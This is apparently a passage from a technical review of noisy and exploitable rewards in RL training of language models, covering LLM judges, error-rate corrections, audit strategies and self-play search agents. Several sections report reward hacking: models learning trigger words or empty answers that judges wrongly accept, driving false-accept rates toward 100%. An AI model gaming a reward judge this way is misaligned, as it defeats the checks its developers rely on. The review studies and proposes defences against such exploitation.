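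On HotpotQA, exact match could check each answer, and an LLM judge could recheck the answers that exact match rejects. In an invented audit of 500 answers, exact match accepted 200 and wrongly rejected 36, a false-reject rate of 36/236, or 15%. But the judge accepted 60 of the answers that exact match had rejected, so using the judge's decisions to estimate the rate would give 60/260, or 23%. This estimate is too high because it counts the judge's false accepts as exact match's mistakes.

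Appeals against rejections address wrongly rejected answers, which are less dangerous than wrongly accepted ones when the LLM judge itself is the reward. If the judge errs mostly by accepting wrong answers, its false-accept rate needs to be measured separately, because appeals don't test the answers it accepted.

### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on maths problems. In one experiment, they added random errors to accurate rewards, with a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 20%. They report that the backward and forward corrections both did better than uncorrected training and came close to training on error-free rewards. When they gave the methods wrong error rates, the backward correction did worse as the assumed rates rose above the true ones, while the forward correction's performance changed little.

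A harder test set the false-reject rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-accept rate at 20% for all of them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six maths benchmarks before training. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. However, because the false-accept rate was the same for every format, the model could not exploit false accepts by changing its format.

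The third experiment used real errors. The table gives the average accuracy on the same six benchmarks. "With appeals" means that the small model could overturn the checker's rejections.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
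| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The LLM judge was a worse reward than the checker for every model, and it left Llama less accurate than before training. The forward correction improved on the checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points when models had a single attempt at each problem. With eight attempts, the corrected versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama solved slightly fewer problems than the versions trained with the checker alone.

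It's unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate. When errors are class-conditional, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the corrected runs also don't divide by the group's standard deviation and, with the forward correction, they learn from groups with identical marks. Either difference could affect accuracy.

The Qwen2.5-Math results warrant particular caution. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on one of the benchmarks by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so the gain probably depends more on Qwen than on the rewards.

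Both corrections also assume that each error depends only on whether the answer is correct. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) tested part of this assumption on 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The correlation between a rule-based checker's errors within a group was 0.53, which makes eight marks about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. Preliminary results for a larger model gave a correlation of 0.66. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions, which Xin doesn't separate from other causes. An LLM judge's errors on repeated answers to one HotpotQA question are probably correlated too, so larger groups would average them out less than the formulas suggest.

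### Two judges with the same false-accept rate

The false-accept rate alone can't show how much harm a judge will do in training. Two judges could each accept 20% of an agent's wrong answers and reject 5% of its correct ones. The first makes its errors at random. The second accepts every wrong answer that has a certain feature, which a fifth of them have, and rejects all other wrong answers.

| Average reward | Random errors | Errors tied to a feature |
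|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answers without the feature | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers with the feature | 0.20 | 1 |

Both judges would have a *J* of 0.75 in an audit before training. With the first judge, a correct answer always has a higher expected reward than a wrong one, and the agent can't raise its reward by choosing a different kind of wrong answer. With the second, a wrong answer with the feature has the highest expected reward. As the agent learns to produce such answers, the false-accept rate rises from 20% towards 100%, and *J* falls from 0.75 towards −0.05.

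The backward correction wouldn't prevent this. Every wrong answer with the feature would get a reward of 1.067, while correct answers would average 1. More generally, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when errors depend on something that also affects which answers the agent gives, a bias remains equal to the covariance between the two.

Egashira and colleagues added specific false accepts to an otherwise correct reward on arithmetic tasks, as Gupta and Joshi describe. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct reward. It fell to 0.6% when the reward accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word, and levelled off at 64.3% with a different trigger. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it didn't earn enough extra reward. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model used it before training.

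By contrast, when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions at random, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

Models also find such features in real judges. In one set of ten runs against an accept/reject judge, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known exploits prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, but a new search found other exploits that worked 9% to 31% of the time. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader every ten steps, models that would otherwise have stopped improving did improve, but later. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect grader every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

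Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false accepts that a model can exploit, but they did find one clear failure on a different kind of error. When Zhu and Kang trained models with wrong reference answers taken from the models' own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Such a reference rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the error depends on the question and the answer, and no single pair of rates describes it. A HotpotQA judge that mistakes Mother Love Bone for the right answer makes the same kind of error.

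### Reference-free judges during training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how false-accept rates change when the judge has no answer key. Two small Qwen models trained on school arithmetic problems, with rewards from judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows some results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

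| Source of reward | False-accept rate at the start | False-accept rate in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 54% | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Answer key | | | 61% | 65% |

None of the judges produced a clear gain in accuracy on new problems, although all of them accepted more answers as training went on. The same training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger test set (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy with the judges isn't evidence against them.

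The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were coherent, not meaningless text. In one example, the model correctly added up several people's pictures until the last sum, where it wrote 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. The closest equivalent in HotpotQA is a well-argued answer that stops one step too early.

The initial error rates would have been a poor basis for a correction. Suppose the strongest judge had given accept/reject rewards and Wang had applied the backward correction with the rates from the start of training. By the end, a wrong answer would have earned an average reward of (0.54 − 0.22)/0.58, or about 0.55, instead of zero. The correction fails in the same way when developers use old error rates for a changed agent, but here training changes the agent at every step.

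Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were initially better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.69. But a judge's initial quality is only a rough guide to how useful its reward will be. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open-ended medical and science questions. When the judge scored answers from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing them, the trained models did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores were not consistently more accurate. One likely reason is that finer scores produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more groups.

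### What a caught false accept should earn

If training keeps changing the judge's error rates, developers can instead check some answers during training and replace the rewards of those that the judge wrongly accepted. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to do this with a limited number of labels, using programming and arithmetic tasks rather than question answering. A weaker test gives the reward, as the judge does here, and a stronger test, which they treat as always right, audits a fraction of the answers that pass.

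Giving a caught false accept the same reward as any other wrong answer may penalize it too little. In the table's example, the judge has accepted one of four answers, and all four are wrong.

| Reward for the accepted wrong answer | Its advantage | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, because nobody checked it | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, as for a rejected answer | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

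With a reward of 0, all four rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from these answers, while the judge still rewards the same mistake in unchecked answers. A reward of −1 exactly reverses the effect of the original reward. In general, if accepted answers get *a* and rejected ones get *b*, the reward that does this is 2*b* − *a*. This also slightly reinforces the other three answers, which are wrong too, but that matters less because the judge already rejects them.

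On LeetCode, a set of programming problems, about a quarter of the model's solutions were false accepts at the start, meaning they passed the simple test without solving the problem. At each training step, Li and colleagues checked the accepted solutions in the eight groups that had the fewest of them. The outcome depended on the size of the reward for the false accepts they caught. When these got the same reward as ordinary failures, 46% of all solutions were false accepts in the last ten of 40 steps. With the reversing penalty, only 0.04% were false accepts.

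### Which accepted answers to check first

GRPO rewards an accepted answer more when few others in its group were accepted. If the judge accepts *k* of *K* answers, each accepted one has an advantage of √((*K* − *k*)/*k*). In a group of 16, this gives:

| Answers accepted | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0 |

A false accept that is the only accepted answer in its group therefore has nearly four times as much influence on the agent's training as one among eight accepted answers, and catching it helps correspondingly more. Li and colleagues check all the accepted answers in a group, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed the initial test, until they have checked a fixed share of the batch's accepted answers, about a third on LeetCode. They prove that this order is best among methods that check whole groups, choose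 them only by the number of accepted answers, and use one fixed penalty, provided that the benefit of checking an answer doesn't rise with that number.

This condition can fail. After false accepts had spread on LeetCode, over 80% of them were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers were accepted, and the groups with the fewest accepted answers no longer contained more false accepts than randomly chosen groups did.

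With the penalty and the share of accepted answers checked held constant, the order made a large difference on LeetCode:

| Accepted answers checked | False accepts in the last ten steps, share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | close to 0% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| None | 53% |

Checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers first also took about half as many labels as either random method. At the start, 55% to 63% of the labels caught a false accept, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Later, as false accepts disappeared, there were fewer accepted answers to check. But checking only a tenth of the accepted answers was not enough, and 40% and 45% of the answers were still false accepts at the end of two such runs. Checking a fifth was enough in both runs with that fraction.

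Li and colleagues also found a way to predict before training whether false accepts would disappear. They applied each checking method to about 1,000 prompts, added up the advantages of all the false accepts, and predicted that false accepts would disappear if the total was negative. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total was less useful, since one method had a more negative total than their own method but did worse in training.

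### When unbiased corrections do worse

In the second task, Countdown-Code, a model combines given numbers to reach a target value and writes the result as a program. Li and colleagues compared their method on this task with checking every accepted answer and with two unbiased corrections, which match a full audit on average.

One of these corrections checks single answers at random and uses inverse-probability weighting to enlarge the penalty for false accepts. With judge rewards of 1 and 0 and 28% of accepted answers checked, a caught false accept would get about −6.1, to make up for those that were missed. Ordinary GRPO handles such an outlier badly because it limits how negative the advantage can become and gives all the other answers in the group nearly the same positive advantage, including false accepts that escaped the check. Li and colleagues therefore ran this correction without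 dividing by the standard deviation. The other correction checks whole groups at random and enlarges the change in their advantages rather than in their rewards.

| Method | Accuracy on new problems, compared with checking the fewest first |
|---|---|
| Checking every accepted answer | between 2.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher |
| Unbiased correction for single answers | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
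| Unbiased correction for whole groups | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |

Each range covers three runs. Starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers required 28% of the full audit's labels, and the unbiased corrections had about the same budget. All the methods reduced false accepts to about 2% or less, so they differ in how well the models learned to solve the problems.

The two corrections must have failed because of the randomness of their estimates and the way they allocate labels, not because of the average update they imitate, since a full audit did about as well as the recommended method. When Li and colleagues gave groups with few accepted answers a higher chance of being checked, the group correction recovered 6.8 points, most of its loss, although they tried this only once. On LeetCode, the group correction did about as well as checking the groups with the fewest accepted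 answers first. For a reward, a slightly biased correction with little noise can therefore be better than an unbiased one with a lot of noise, though the priority is different when reporting an average score.

These experiments cover models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and only 40 steps of training, starting after false accepts had already become common. They also depend on a reliable stronger test, and exact match would be a poor choice on HotpotQA. In the invented audit, 36 of the 60 answers that exact match recorded as false accepts were correct, so 60% of the penalties would fall on correct answers. Human review would avoid this, but one of the Countdown-Code runs used 1,498 labels in its 40 steps, and a reviewer would have to supply each batch of labels before training could continue.

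### Search agents that write their own questions

Some search agents train without an outside answer key. In Dr. Zero, a system by Yue and colleagues, one model reads a document and writes a question and its answer. A second model, the solver, searches for the answer and earns a reward if its answer matches the writer's. The question writer is rewarded for difficult questions that can still be solved. It gets 1 if one of the solver's five attempts matches, and the reward falls to 0.25 for four matches and zero for five. It also gets zero if no attempt matches.

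Dr. Zero rewards agreement between a question writer and a solver instead of using a judge, which produces false accepts when both give the same wrong answer. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Dr. Zero for three rounds with two Qwen models, then had GPT-6 Astra check the saved answers against the source documents. In the first round, the writer and solver agreed on a wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger one, and by the third round these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. The solver trains on a wrong answer from the writer and then gives the same answer to a later question about that document, and the match rewards the writer.

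Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model answers each new question three times with the source document and three times without it. The question stays in the training set only if the two majority answers agree, and the agreed answer replaces the original one. The second remedy, CrossFit, splits the documents in half and trains an extra solver on each half. Each solver then scores questions from the half it wasn't trained on, so it has never learned from the writer's mistakes about those documents. The main solver still trains on both halves.

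| Training method | Agreement on a wrong answer, smaller / larger model | HotpotQA accuracy, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% / 8.8% | 36.5% / 37.0% |
| Repeated answers | 5.7% / 7.2% | 37.5% / 39.0% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 46.0% / 49.0% |
| Both | 2.0% / 1.7% | 47.5% / 48.5% |

Each HotpotQA score comes from only 200 questions, but CrossFit also beat Dr. Zero on the six other benchmarks. Its average gain was 8.8 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference, so some wrong answers may get credit. No person checked the disputed cases in the audit.

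A further test on 3,000 saved questions shows that separating documents matters more than adding solvers. With the original solver, the two sides agreed on a wrong answer in 5.8% and 7.3% of cases. Extra solvers trained on the same documents as the questions did slightly worse, at 6.4% and 8.7%. Splitting the questions at random lowered the rates only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions about one document could be in both halves. Splitting by document lowered them to 0.4% and 0.1%.

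A developer who fine-tunes a HotpotQA judge on the agent's earlier answers could use a similar split by Wikipedia article. The split would not remove errors that the judge and the agent both learned before this training.
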